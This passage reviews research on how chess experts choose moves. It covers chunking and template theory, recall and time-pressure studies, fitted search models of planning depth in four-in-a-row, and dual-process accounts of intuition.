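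Templates explain large chunks, since a player who rebuilds a template places a dozen or more pieces without a long pause. They explain why recall survives interruption, since the contents of the slots are already in long-term memory. They also explain why masters can remember several boards, when under the original theory a single board should nearly fill short-term memory. Most strong players who saw a series of positions for a few seconds each could recall four or five of them reasonably well. One player whom Gobet and Simon trained in a memory technique managed nine, placing as many as 160 pieces correctly.

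The account of interruptions is incomplete. Gobet suggests that a template stays active for a while after use, which would help the player find it again once its label has left short-term memory. As of 1998, the computer version of the theory did not include this. Templates also take a long time to learn, perhaps hours each, so class A players should have few of them. The theory therefore explains less in cases where weaker players also resist interruption.

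The main rival to template theory is the theory of long-term working memory, which Ericsson and Kintsch proposed in 1995. They argued that experts build a permanent mental framework, in chess something like a 64-square board, and use it to store new information directly in long-term memory. If masters can quickly attach any piece to any square, they should recall random positions fairly easily. But masters who studied a random board for a minute placed only about 17 of its 26 pieces correctly. Gobet acknowledged that a looser version of the theory, in which experts store patterns rather than single pieces, fits the results better, but its explanation is then much the same as that of chunking. He judged template theory the best of the four he compared, but he helped develop it, and the rival theories were often too vague to test fairly.

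On this account, templates make search easier. They contain likely moves, so the player has fewer to try at each node, and their slots let the player store an imagined position quickly instead of rebuilding it from single pieces. Templates can also make search less necessary, because they can contain plans and other information about a type of position, leaving the player less to work out. In their reply to Holding, Gobet and Simon cite a 1997 formal model by Gobet in which stronger players are better able to search but may not need to do so in most positions.

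This fits the mixed findings on depth, with strong players searching far in hard positions and briefly in easy ones. It also makes the theory difficult to test by counting plies. Templates could either help masters calculate or reduce their need to, so the theory can explain both more search and less. To test it, researchers would have to specify in advance which positions a player has templates for.

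### From remembering a position to choosing a move

None of these experiments asked anyone to play chess, so they did not test the claim that chunks lead players to good moves. Holding disputed that claim on several grounds, one of which was that pawn structures suggest few moves. More than half of the chunks that Chase and Simon's master recalled contained a chain of pawns, and over three-quarters were pawn chains, castled kings or clusters of pieces of one colour. Gobet and Simon replied that players choose squares for their pieces by looking at the pawns, and often mention pawn structure when they think aloud. Their reply holds for plans, but several moves can serve the same plan, and a player still has to choose among them.

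In 1982, Holding and Reynolds tested the connection between recall and skill in players who ranged from novices to experts. They used semi-random positions, which contain few familiar patterns. After seeing each position for a few seconds, the stronger players recalled it no better than the weaker ones, but they searched more effectively for the best move. If skill consisted only in recognizing a pattern and playing the move that goes with it, players with equal recall should have chosen equally well.

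Gobet and Simon answered that recognition continues during the search. A memory test on the starting position does not measure the patterns that a player recognizes two or three moves later, and these may lead the stronger player to a good move. The reply is consistent with what Chase and Simon wrote in 1973. But after four plies most of the pieces still stand where the experimenters put them, so the helpful patterns would have to be small and local, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once. The large chunks and templates that explain masters' recall could hardly help in such positions.

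The recall result may also be less clear than it looks, because differences on random boards are small and a single experiment can easily miss them. In 1987, Lories gave players a full minute with the positions from Holding and Reynolds's study, and the stronger players recalled more. Still, remembering an extra piece or so is unlikely to explain a clear difference in search quality. Holding and Reynolds's experiment shows that strong players have abilities that help them even when the board looks unfamiliar. Holding thought these were search and evaluation, guided by general knowledge of the game.

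Recall data alone do not show how a player chooses a move. Good recall could even result from thinking well about a position. In 1979 Lane and Robertson asked some players to judge a position and look for the best move, and others to count the pieces on white and black squares. At every skill level, those who had looked for a move remembered the position better, unless the players knew that a memory test was coming. A master who understands a position within seconds may remember it for that reason, whether or not the patterns he remembers suggested his move.

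Problem-solving experiments provide more direct evidence. Saariluoma gave players positions with two forced checkmates, a familiar one and a shorter but unusual one. The players tended to choose the familiar one, so a known pattern influenced their choice for the worse. In 1995 Robbins and colleagues had players perform a second task while they memorized positions or solved chess problems. Repeating words had little effect, but a task that occupied visual and spatial memory reduced recall by more than two-thirds and performance on the problems by about a third. Remembering a position and finding a move evidently draw on some of the same resources. But a player needs visual memory both to recognize the present position and to imagine future ones, so the result does not show which process produced the move.

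Charness tested one player twice, nine years apart, as the player's rating rose from about 1600 to just over 2400. At the second test, the player chose moves faster, considered fewer base moves, and had larger chunks, all of which fits the chunking theory. But he had recalled the positions almost perfectly at the first test, when he was a class B player, so his recall score had almost no room to rise with his rating.

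## Studies of limited time: what fast choice can and cannot do

De Groot thought that Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes. If recognition supplies most of a master's skill, a master should play almost as well when forced to move quickly, because recognition takes seconds and calculation takes much longer. Researchers have tested this by comparing ordinary tournament games with blitz, in which each player has about five minutes for the whole game, and with simultaneous exhibitions, in which one player divides the time among several opponents. Others have asked players for an immediate choice, given them several minutes to reconsider, and compared the two moves.

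### What a shorter clock takes away

A master who plays almost as well at high speed may still be calculating. Five minutes for 40 moves is 7.5 seconds a move, compared with about three minutes in a classical tournament game. The masters in Gobet's Swiss sample voiced 4.8 nodes a minute, which would give a blitz player less than one node per move. But calculating silently is probably faster than calculating aloud, and blitz players don't start afresh at every move. They can think during the opponent's turn, and when the game follows a line they have already worked out, they only have to extend it.

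Cutting the time also reduces search depth only slightly, because the number of lines multiplies with every ply. With a sixth of the time, a player who considers three moves at each node loses log 6 / log 3, or about 1.6 plies, and one who considers all thirty legal moves loses about half a ply. Human search is less regular than this, but the calculation shows that even a player who relied entirely on search could play six times faster without losing much depth.

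A large drop in quality of play at high speed would be ambiguous too. Players also recognize patterns in the positions they imagine, so less time to search means fewer chances to recognize anything. In *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, his 2003 reply to two critics of the recognition theory, Gobet pointed out that the theory therefore predicts some decline. In his 1997 model, given 150,000 chunks to approximate a grandmaster's knowledge, templates generate 62 per cent of the moves considered in look-ahead, smaller chunks 23 per cent, and general rules of thumb the other 15 per cent.

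Game results can also hide how much worse people play in blitz, because both players are usually short of time. If four players rated 2400, 2200, 2000 and 1800 all play 300 points worse in blitz, their scores against each other stay the same, and blitz ratings calculated from those games show no loss. To detect the loss, a researcher has to grade the moves themselves or find games in which only one side is hurried.

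### Speed games, simultaneous games and blitz

In 1988, Calderwood, Klein and Crandall had two grandmasters grade the moves that masters and class B players made in speed games and normal games. Move quality seemed to drop only slightly in speed games, and supporters of the recognition theory cited the result. Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst, to whom Gobet was replying, objected that the grades had failed to distinguish masters from class B players even in normal games. Those two classes are at least 400 rating points apart, so grades too coarse to show that difference could easily have missed a drop in quality from playing fast.

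Simultaneous play comes closer to putting only one side under time pressure. In *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (1996), Gobet and Simon analysed matches in which Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played national teams of four to eight players at once. If six opponents each spend three minutes on a move, he has about half a minute for each reply. His results corresponded to a rating about 100 points below his tournament rating. Gobet and Simon considered this a slight drop and concluded that recognition contributes more than look-ahead to play at that level.

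van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007), in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, doubted that Kasparov would have called it slight. At the time of the matches, a loss of 100 points would have taken him from first place in the world to about tenth, and by 2007 it would have meant about sixtieth. The disagreement is partly over what to compare the loss with. After Gobet added four more matches, Kasparov's median performance was 2682, still far above the 2500 required for the grandmaster title. He lost a good deal by the standards of his rivals and very little by the standards of chess players in general.

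The figure of 100 points is uncertain. The middle half of Kasparov's match performances spanned about 200 rating points. Much of that spread could be chance, because scoring five points instead of four in a six-game match raises the performance rating by roughly 150. The evidence also comes from a single, exceptional player.

Blitz tournaments provide data on many players. In *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, Burns (2004) reasoned that if players differ mainly in fast processes, those who do well in normal chess should also do well in blitz. Across three samples of blitz tournaments, the strongest correlation between blitz performance and players' ratings was 0.9. In that sample, blitz performance accounted for 81 per cent of the variation in ratings, although players had less than 5 per cent of the normal thinking time.

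This is the best evidence that most of what separates strong players from weaker ones is available within seconds. It doesn't show how well anyone played, since the four imaginary players above would produce a perfect correlation even though each lost 300 points. It also doesn't show that the fast ability is recognition, because Connors and colleagues found that titled players search faster than others, and someone who calculates quickly will have an advantage under any time limit. Burns himself wrote that search is "undoubtedly important".

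He also tested a second prediction. With less time to search, the differences between players should shrink, but if strong players depend more on recognition, the differences among them should shrink less. His data supported both parts of this prediction.

### Less predictable results and more blunders

Van Harreveld and his co-authors also found that the difference in skill between two opponents predicted the result less well as time limits became tighter, but they found no exemption for strong players. The pattern appeared both among players of various strengths on an online chess server, where people choose how much time each side gets, and in world championship matches. The researchers concluded that slow processes are at least as important for strong players as for weak ones.

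These results are compatible with the high correlation that Burns reported. If every 200-point gap shrank to 150 in blitz, the stronger player would win less often, but the players would keep the same order and relative spacing, so the correlation would still be perfect. The conflict is over whether the effect fades among the strongest players. Game results may not settle this, because fast games contain more accidents, such as running out of time in a winning position or leaving a piece undefended. These accidents make results less predictable whichever mental process is responsible.

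Chabris and Hearst counted errors instead of using game results. They took games from six editions of the Monaco tournament, where leading grandmasters played rapid games, averaging less than 30 seconds a move, and blindfold games, in which they could not see the position, at about the same speed. They compared these with classical games between the same players. They checked the moves with a strong chess program and generally counted a move as a blunder if it was at least 1.5 pawns worse than the program's choice.

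The grandmasters made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in classical games, 6.85 in rapid games and 7.63 in blindfold games. In 40-move games, a player would blunder about once every five classical games and once every three or four rapid ones. The rapid blunders were also about half a pawn larger on average. Stricter definitions of a blunder, up to nine pawns, gave the same pattern. Chabris and Hearst called the decline in play at faster speeds "definite and substantial" and argued that search matters more than Chase and Simon had claimed.

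Gobet read the same figures as support for recognition. Thinking time had fallen more than sixfold, yet blunders had risen by only 36.5 per cent, or by fewer than two per thousand moves. He argued that such a cut would have caused more blunders if skill depended mainly on search. But he assumed that blunders should rise in proportion to the number of nodes lost, and a sixfold cut in nodes makes a search only a ply or two shallower. Without a prediction of how many blunders those plies prevent, the modest rise doesn't favour either search or recognition.

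His criticisms of the method are stronger. The significance test treated moves as independent, although one blunder may lead to another, and a few players could have made most of the errors. The program also detected only gross tactical mistakes, while top games are more often lost when small ones accumulate. This last objection also weakens his own argument, because if small errors multiplied in rapid games too, the blunder count understates how much worse the grandmasters played.

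More surprisingly, the grandmasters did not make reliably more blunders in blindfold games than in rapid games, where they could see the board. They may have chosen quieter, safer positions in the blindfold games, which would hide some of the harm from not seeing the pieces. Chabris and Hearst suggested that visualization is a neglected link between recognizing a pattern and choosing a move. Gobet replied that chunking theory had included imagined positions from the start.

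### The first move and the final move

Comparing a person's early and late choices measures more directly what thinking adds. In *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts' superior tactical decision-making*, Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues (2012) had two groups of players, the stronger with an average rating of 2194, solve tactical problems with clear best moves. They compared the first move each player mentioned with the one chosen after five minutes, and scored both with chess software. Both groups chose significantly better moves after deliberation, on both easy and difficult problems.

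The comparison probably exaggerates the gain from thinking longer. Players thinking aloud may mention a move only to dismiss it, and might have chosen a different one if forced to play at once. Tactical problems also reward calculation more than most positions do. Still, five minutes helped players rated around 2200 even on easy problems, which suggests that their first ideas were not usually as good as their considered ones, despite thousands of hours of experience.

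Johnson and Raab's Take-the-First rule (2003) predicts the opposite. On their account, an experienced person thinks of good options before bad ones, stops after three or four, and usually does best to choose the first. *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition* (Medvegy, Raab and colleagues, 2022) tested the rule on 34 chess players, most of them competitors at a European university championship. The players saw four positions, two that called for a tactical blow and two for a long-term plan, without knowing which were which. They had 15 seconds to write down a move, 45 seconds to list other candidates, and four more minutes to choose a final move. Two grandmasters, with help from Stockfish, graded the moves from 1 for a losing blunder to 5 for the best move.

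The average grade rose from 3.05 for the fast choices to 3.36 for the final ones. The improvement came from players rated below 2400, in the tactical positions. The ten players above that level, six grandmasters and four international masters with an average rating of 2506, did as well in 15 seconds as in five minutes. Their first candidate was also better than their second or third, whereas weaker players listed theirs in no particular order of quality. Medvegy and colleagues had expected the best players to consider fewer options, but these players listed 3.6 on average, against 3.0 and 2.8 in the other two groups, although the differences may be due to chance.

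It is easy to read too much into the study's main result. The top group's ten players each chose moves in four positions, giving only forty pairs of moves, graded on a five-point scale. When Medvegy and colleagues tested whether the benefit of extra time depended on skill, the result fell short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). The players had also just written down a move, which may have made them reluctant to change it. The data are consistent with masters gaining nothing from more time, but also with a moderate gain that forty pairs were too few to detect.

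Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, repeated the procedure online with the same four positions and 92 weaker players from the German chess federation's mailing list. They kept the first move they thought of as their final choice in 37 per cent of cases overall (28 per cent in the tactical positions and 47 per cent in the strategic ones). The players' first candidates were not reliably better than their later ones. Raab and colleagues concluded that the Take-the-First rule works dependably only for more skilled players.

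They also concluded that intuitive choices were no worse than deliberate ones, which is hard to reconcile with their own averages.

| Average grade (1–5) | Fast choice | After more time | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All positions | 2.32 | 2.93 | 0.61 |
| Tactical positions | 2.22 | 3.11 | 0.89 |
| Strategic positions | 2.41 | 2.75 | 0.34 |

The overall gain is twice that in the original study. In a rough calculation that counts each player's four answers as one observation, the gain is still about three standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. The grades are imperfect, since in one of the tactical positions Stockfish rated another move above the one given full marks. But the players' moves also improved with time when scored by Stockfish. The replication therefore supports Moxley and colleagues' finding that players below master level benefit from thinking, and adds the finding that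 they benefit most in tactical positions.

### When thinking is worth the time

Outside the laboratory, players decide for themselves when to stop and think. Whether they do so sensibly depends on how much a position rewards thought, and Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, found a way to measure that. They asked Stockfish for its preferred move after a search to depth 1 and again after a search to depth 15, then used the deeper search to evaluate both moves. The value of computation is the difference:

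value of computation = U(deep move) − U(shallow move)

U is the estimated probability of winning after the move. If the move chosen by a shallow search gives a player a 50 per cent chance of winning and the move chosen by a deep search gives 65 per cent, the value of computation is 0.15. If both searches choose the same move, the value is zero.

In a large collection of online games, players spent more time on positions where the value of computation was higher, and the relationship was stronger among better players. Strong players therefore seem to have some idea of whether calculation will help in a position before they have done much of it. Recognition is a plausible source of that judgement, although the timing data can't confirm this. The measure is also only a rough stand-in for human thought, because it uses a depth-1 search with Stockfish's evaluation to represent a player's first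 impression, and a master may see at once a move that the engine finds only after searching several plies.

Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, asked whether the extra time produced better moves. They selected two middlegame positions that had occurred many times on Lichess in 2022 and 2023. The value of computation was zero in one position. It was about 0.15 in the other, because a natural bishop move looked best at depth 1 but a queen move was better. They had more than 12,000 moves for each position, from games with time limits from one minute per player to fifteen minutes with ten seconds added after every move.

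More time made no difference to move quality in the first position. In the second, players with more time thought longer and chose better, but the improvement soon levelled off. The weakest players gained most. The strongest already chose quite well in one-minute games, but with more time they also improved and increasingly agreed on the same moves. Time remaining on the clock had much the same effects as the overall time limit.

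Because so many people faced the same position, differences in difficulty can't explain these results. But the players chose their own time limits, so those who prefer slow games may differ in other ways from those who prefer fast ones. Two positions are also few to generalize from. More time doesn't help in every game, either. In an experiment with a four-in-a-row game, people who had longer for each move planned further ahead but played no better.

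Studies of how long players actually thought can seem to show the opposite. Neuroscience News' *Thinking Longer Leads to Worse Decisions* describes an analysis of professional tournament games that found longer thought was associated with worse moves, even among positions of equal objective difficulty. Silicon Canals reports that players with more time overall chose better moves, but within a game, the moves they spent longest on tended to be worse.

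In the second pattern, long thought is more a sign of difficulty than a cause of bad moves. A player who sees a good move and finds nothing wrong with it plays it quickly, while one who can't decide between three unclear moves keeps thinking. Holding the engine's measure of difficulty constant doesn't solve this, because a position can be difficult for one player and familiar to another of the same rating. Comparing what people do with more and less time available is a better test, and it shows that they choose better with more time whenever the position offers something to find.

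### What a master's first move is worth

A master's quick choice can be better than a weaker player's considered one. If the ten masters in the 2022 experiment gained nothing from extra time, their fast choices averaged about 3.75, the same as their overall grade. The other two groups then account for all of the improvement, which puts the final choices of players rated 2000 to 2399 at roughly 3.5. The difference between the masters and this group was not statistically reliable, but its direction agrees with de Groot's remark about Euwe. Charness also observed in 1981 that strong players sometimes find the best move in under ten seconds with very little search.

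The benefit of further thought depends on the player's skill and the position. Players rated below about 2200 clearly gain from a few minutes' thought, especially in tactical positions, where a single reply can refute an attractive move. When the obvious move is the best one, players of any strength gain little. For grandmasters, Medvegy and colleagues found no benefit from extra time, while Chabris and Hearst found fewer blunders. These findings are compatible because the difference between rapid and classical games was only one extra blunder in about 550 moves. The forty pairs of choices in the first study could hardly have revealed an effect of that size, even if the test positions were several times harder than average.

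The same small error rate matters more over a whole career. A grandmaster's first idea is usually good enough to play, and playing first ideas would beat most opponents. Against another grandmaster, whose first ideas are also good, an occasional mistake that only calculation would have corrected can decide the game.

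## Fitted models of play: planning depth in four-in-a-row

Think-aloud protocols, clocks and recall scores give only indirect evidence about search, because planning can't be observed directly. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to address this, which doesn't require players to report their thoughts. A researcher writes a program that chooses moves by a specified kind of search, adjusts its settings until it predicts a person's choices as well as possible, and then checks how far ahead the adjusted program searches.

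Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, used this method to test whether people plan further ahead as they improve. They avoided chess because it is too complex for this purpose, and earlier attempts to predict individual players' moves had little success. Many planning tasks in psychology are too simple, lasting only a few choices, so even a perfect player can't plan far ahead.

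Their game, four-in-a-row, falls between these extremes. Two players take turns placing a piece on any empty square of a four-by-nine board, and the first to get four in a line wins. The rules take a minute to learn, but the game has about 1.2 × 10<sup>16</sup> unfinished positions.

### How the model chooses a move

The model scores a position with a weighted sum, much like Shannon's formula for chess. It counts five features for each player: how close the pieces are to the centre, adjacent pairs, pairs with a gap, threes and completed fours. A pair or a three counts only if the player can still complete the line. The value of the position is one player's weighted total minus the other's. For example, if a pair has a weight of 1 and a three has a weight of 5, a player with two pairs and a three, facing an opponent with one pair, has a position worth 2 + 5 − 1 = 6. Another parameter changes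 the weights for whichever side is to move, because a player with a three can win immediately on their own turn, but otherwise the opponent can block it.

The model then builds a tree by best-first search, which always extends the line that looks best so far, called the principal variation. At each step it evaluates every legal move from the end of that line and prunes those valued too far below the best one. It then passes the remaining values back up the tree, assuming that each side will choose its best move.

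Van Opheusden and colleagues illustrate a step of the search with a position in which Black has two candidate moves, initially valued at 2.3 and 1.8. The search extends the first move and evaluates three replies by White, which leave Black with 5.2, 4.8 and 0.3. White will choose the last, so the value of Black's move falls from 2.3 to 0.3. The second move now has the higher value, so the search extends it next. If White has a reply to that move that leaves Black with less than 0.3, the search returns to the first move. De Groot's players returned to moves in a similar way.

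After each step the search stops with a fixed probability, so its length varies at random. To reproduce human mistakes, the model adds noise to every evaluation and occasionally plays a random move. It also drops some features before each search, so it may ignore a particular three in a row throughout the tree. It can then prune its own winning move or fail to block the opponent's, as people sometimes do.

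The model has ten settings. To fit them to a player, van Opheusden and colleagues ran it repeatedly in the positions the player had faced and looked for the settings that made the player's actual moves most probable. They then reduced the settings to three measures:

- **Planning depth** is the average length of the fitted model's principal variation, in plies, across 5,482 test positions.
- **Feature drop rate** is the probability that the model leaves out any given feature.
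- **Heuristic quality** is the correlation between the weighted sum and the true result under perfect play.

Planning depth is therefore a property of the fitted model, not a count of anything the player said or did. It depends mainly on the model's stopping probability.

### Checks on the model

In the first experiment, 40 people played each other without a time limit. The model predicted 40.8 per cent of the moves left out of the fitting. With 24 squares empty, a random guess would be right about 4 per cent of the time. Testing on unused moves is important because each player supplied only about 137 moves, which is few for estimating ten settings.

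A model can predict moves well without choosing them as people do. Van Opheusden and colleagues therefore fitted their model to moves alone and used it to predict other behaviour. With an added rule that ends the search when the decision is unlikely to change, the model searched more in positions where players tended to take longer. The average correlation was 0.35, so the amount of search accounts for only about 12 per cent of the variation in thinking time.

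Eye movements matched the search more closely. In ten players, the correlation between the squares they looked at and the squares the search visited averaged 0.54. People may look at squares near existing threats whether or not they are calculating, which could explain part of the correlation. But players also looked more at squares up to seven plies deep in the model's principal variation. This link was strongest for the nearest moves.

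Van Opheusden and colleagues also compared the model with 22 alternatives. Some lacked one component, such as search or a particular feature, and others replaced a component, for example by searching every line to the same depth or using Monte Carlo tree search. Good predictions required a value function based on features, a tree search and some way of overlooking things. In one position, the version without search favored a losing move, while the full model found a draw that depended on a forced sequence of ten moves. These comparisons are good evidence that people search in this game, but weaker evidence for each detail of the algorithm, because the researchers chose their main model as a simple representative of a class of models that predicted well.

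### What changes with practice

Thirty people then played against computer opponents for about three and a half hours over five sessions. Their ratings rose by 90 ± 26 Elo points (± standard error) between the first session and the last. A player rated 90 points above an opponent is expected to score about 63 per cent against them. Van Opheusden and colleagues attributed 36 ± 11 points of the gain to deeper planning and 46 ± 12 to fewer overlooked features. They found that changes in the feature weights lowered ratings by 6.6 ± 3.5 points. The estimates for planning and overlooked features are too close to show which improvement mattered more. Together, the three effects account for about 75 points, so some of the gain remains unexplained.

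Players also moved slightly faster in later sessions, so they didn't search deeper simply by thinking longer.

Van Opheusden and colleagues also randomly picked 1,000 mobile app users who had played at least 100 games, and fitted the model to each user's games in blocks of 20. In a third experiment, 30 laboratory players had 5, 10 or 20 seconds for each move. The table gives approximate changes, calculated from the trends reported for each experiment.

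| Measure | Five sessions | App, first to fifth block | Limit raised from 5 to 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo rating | +90 | +90 | −30 (not reliable) |
| Planning depth in plies | +1.0 | +0.9 | +0.6 |
| Feature drop rate, percentage points | −4.8 | −2.1 | +4.1 |
| Heuristic quality | −0.03 | +0.05 | +0.01 (not reliable) |

App users got better at weighing features and laboratory players did not, probably because the app users started out worse at it. Their heuristic quality was 0.48 in their first 20 games, compared with 0.53 in the laboratory players' first session, and they ended roughly where the laboratory players began. The sample excludes users who gave up before 100 games, who may have improved less.

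The time-limit experiment is harder to interpret because players given more time searched deeper but played no better. The deeper search is expected if the measure reflects the amount of computation. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that players also overlooked more features at the longest time limit, which cancelled the benefit of searching deeper. It isn't obvious why extra time would make people less attentive.

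The result is weak evidence about whether deeper search helps, because the experiment was too small. In the learning experiment, an extra ply was worth about 35 rating points, so an extra 0.6 plies should add about 20. The standard error of the change in rating between the shortest and longest time limits was about 24 points, so an experiment with thirty players would probably not have detected that gain even if nothing had offset it.

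### Recognition as a cause of deeper search

Better recognition could explain the deeper search. Van Opheusden and colleagues propose that practice improves a player's perception of relevant features, so the player can evaluate more positions per second and search further in the same time.

They base the proposal on a memory experiment like de Groot's. Nineteen people who had completed the learning experiment and nineteen who had never played saw positions for ten seconds and then rebuilt them. The trained players missed fewer pieces and were better at reproducing features such as threes. In one position, 16 of the 19 trained players rebuilt a three in a row correctly, compared with 8 of the 19 newcomers.

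This shows that players learn to see the board in terms of the game, but it doesn't test the rest of the explanation. Nobody measured how quickly either group evaluated positions. The newcomers also thought they were memorizing patterns of squares and circles, so they had no reason to treat three in a row as special. Comparing stronger and weaker players who all knew the rules would be a better test. Players searched deeper while moving faster, which fits the proposal, but they could also have become quicker at imagining moves.

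The proposal also affects how to interpret the 46 points attributed to fewer oversights. Van Opheusden and colleagues describe a dropped feature as a lapse of attention, but Chase and Simon might equally have called it a failure to recognize a pattern. If that reading is right, recognition directly accounts for about as much of the improvement as search does, and it may also have contributed to the gain from search.

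Gobet, a leading defender of the recognition theory, accepted the main result. In *Searching for answers* (2023), he and Waters write that the study shows players searching deeper as they improve, and call it a contribution to the debate over recognition and look-ahead. They also describe the game as relatively simple. Gobet could accept the result without giving up his theory, since he had already argued in *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving* (1997) that templates make search easier.

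### How deep is a planning depth of five?

The fitted depths are mostly between four and six plies, which is more than players reported or earlier studies had found. Noise in the model accumulates along each line, so the first few moves form a definite plan and later ones are vague. Van Opheusden and colleagues don't claim that people foresee all of them clearly.

The random stopping rule also inflates the estimated depth. People tend to stop when more thought is unlikely to change their minds, while the model often keeps searching after its choice has settled. A stopping rule closer to what people do gives a lower estimate, but how much lower depends on a threshold that researchers cannot infer from moves alone. The finding that depth increases with skill is more secure, because it held across a range of thresholds and in all the alternative models for which the researchers could calculate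 depth.

The study is weaker evidence about chess masters, because its most practised laboratory players had spent a few hours on the game, while masters have spent thousands on theirs. Four-in-a-row also has few patterns to learn, and the players seemed to know roughly what each was worth from the start, so gains in knowledge could explain less of their improvement than they could in chess. Van Opheusden and colleagues expect chess experts to benefit from knowing many features that beginners can't easily discover.

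Later work suggests that people may search much less when a game is new to them. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 238 people to judge how 121 unfamiliar board games would turn out, without playing them. A model that looked only one move ahead accounted for 81 per cent of the variation in the average judgements, compared with 65 per cent for a version of the four-in-a-row model that searched about five plies deep. The one-step model also matched people's first games fairly well.

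A planning depth of about five in a player's first session of four-in-a-row is hard to reconcile with this. Half an hour of play may be enough to deepen a person's search. The two studies also used different models, and judging whether a game is fair is a different task from choosing a move.

Comparing human planning depth with that of machines is similarly difficult. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had large language models play four-in-a-row and reconstructed search trees from the reasoning that 14 of the models wrote out before moving. The average maximum depth ranged from 1.0 to 3.5 plies. But these trees contain only what the models wrote, just as a protocol contains only what a player says, whereas van Opheusden and colleagues inferred human depth from moves. Chen and colleagues warn that this difference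 limits the comparison.

Chen and colleagues have stronger evidence on how the language models used deeper lines. A formula that ignored everything beyond the first ply predicted the models' moves better than one that used the whole tree, whereas the opposite was true for people. The researchers then deleted parts of the written reasoning in three models and had them choose again. Deleting the concluding statement and all analysis of the chosen move changed the choice in 32 to 60 per cent of turns. When they restored only the text about the move and its immediate consequences, the choice changed in less than 5 per cent of turns. Restoring the deeper analysis as well made almost no further difference.

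### Using a network to find what the model misses

If a model predicts 40.8 per cent of moves correctly, some of the rest may be unpredictable. Checking its errors one by one is little help in identifying them, because most positions beyond the opening occur only once, even in millions of games. A single odd move could be a slip or part of a habit the model doesn't capture.

Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma (2023), in *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, separated the two by training networks to predict human moves. They used 10.9 million games from the app and made the networks larger until their predictions stopped improving. A network can combine evidence from similar positions, so it gives an estimate of how predictable people are. The best one predicted 41.7 per cent of moves in games it had not seen, and the search model predicted 34.9 per cent. (The search model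 did worse than in the laboratory partly because it now had to use the same settings for everyone.)

Kuperwajs and colleagues looked for positions where the network and the search model disagreed most, and tried three changes:

1. Users often opened in a corner, especially the upper left, for no strategic reason. Adding this preference improved the predictions slightly.
2. The search model sometimes ignored an immediate threat because a promising attack elsewhere made the defensive move look poor, and it pruned that move before examining it. Giving extra weight to the opponent's threats produced the largest improvement.
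3. People seemed to build or block lines that no longer had room for four pieces. Adding these "phantom" features gave no further improvement, so the study provides no evidence that people use them.

The second change affects how much of the model's choice comes from recognition and how much from search. People usually notice an immediate threat, but the original model had no reliable way to include the defensive move in its search. Even with the new weight, the model closed only about a tenth of the gap to the network in the probability assigned to people's moves, and the rest of the gap is still unexplained.

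The network predicts those moves in a forward pass, but it may have learned to approximate the results of people's search. Its advantage therefore doesn't show that people choose without searching.

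## Theory: two kinds of thinking and the reuse of computation

If a network can learn the results of people's search and reproduce them in a single pass, perhaps a chess master's brain does something similar. A move that comes to mind at once may be the product of calculation the master did years ago. Dual-process theory, from which Anthony and colleagues took their vocabulary, is about how people produce fast and slow answers, and doesn't directly address this possibility. The theory of amortized inference explains why a mind or machine that faces many similar problems would keep the results of its earlier work, and what errors to expect when it does.

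### System 1 and System 2

Psychologists began to develop dual-process theories of reasoning in the 1970s and 1980s. In 1984, Jonathan Evans proposed that heuristic processes, which work outside awareness, select what seems relevant in a problem, and that analytic processes then reason about what was selected. Keith Stanovich introduced the neutral labels System 1 and System 2 in 1999. Daniel Kahneman made these labels famous, mainly through his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, whose title Anthony and colleagues adapted. Güss and Powell (2026) still rank the theory among the most influential in cognitive psychology.

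Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describe System 1 operations, such as noticing that a friend on the phone sounds tired, as automatic, involuntary and almost effortless. System 2 operations, such as working out 17 × 24 or turning left into heavy traffic, are controlled, voluntary and effortful, and they draw on a limited supply of attention.

System 2 also monitors the answers that System 1 produces. Suppose a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people who are asked for the price of the ball think at once of 10 cents. A quick check shows that this is wrong, because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The ball costs 5 cents. About half the students at universities such as MIT and Harvard give the wrong answer, as do about 90 per cent at somewhat less selective ones. Many of these students never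 check their first answer, although they can all do the sum.

Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, use the term default-interventionist for an arrangement in which a fast process supplies a default answer and a slower one may intervene. In 1996, the psychologist Steven Sloman proposed a rival arrangement in which the two processes run in parallel and any conflict between them has to be resolved afterwards.

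The default-interventionist version fits the experiments in which weaker chess players improved on a 15-second choice when given several more minutes. But "correction" poorly describes what a player does in those minutes. If players also recognize patterns in the positions they imagine, as chunking theory holds, the slow process relies on the fast one at every step.

Gary Klein found a similar mixture among fire crew commanders. They usually thought of only one option, though he had expected them to compare two. They imagined carrying it out, changed it if they foresaw a problem, and considered another only if they couldn't fix the first. Kahneman and Klein attribute the initial idea to System 1 and the imagined trial to System 2. Chess players usually compare several moves, but they also begin with an idea they haven't calculated and then test it.

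### When intuition deserves trust

Herbert Simon wrote in 1992 that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A cue in the situation gives the expert access to information in memory, and that information provides the answer. Kahneman and Klein both accept this definition, despite having spent their careers studying people's errors and experts' successes, respectively.

If intuition is recognition, we should trust it only when the environment contains valid cues and the person has had enough opportunity to learn them. Valid cues are regular signs of what is happening or what will happen next. A nurse on a ward for newborns can sense an infection before the blood test shows it, because sick infants show early signs and the nurse has seen many of them. A stock trader has plenty of practice but no such cues, because any public information that predicted a share's price would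 already have changed the price.

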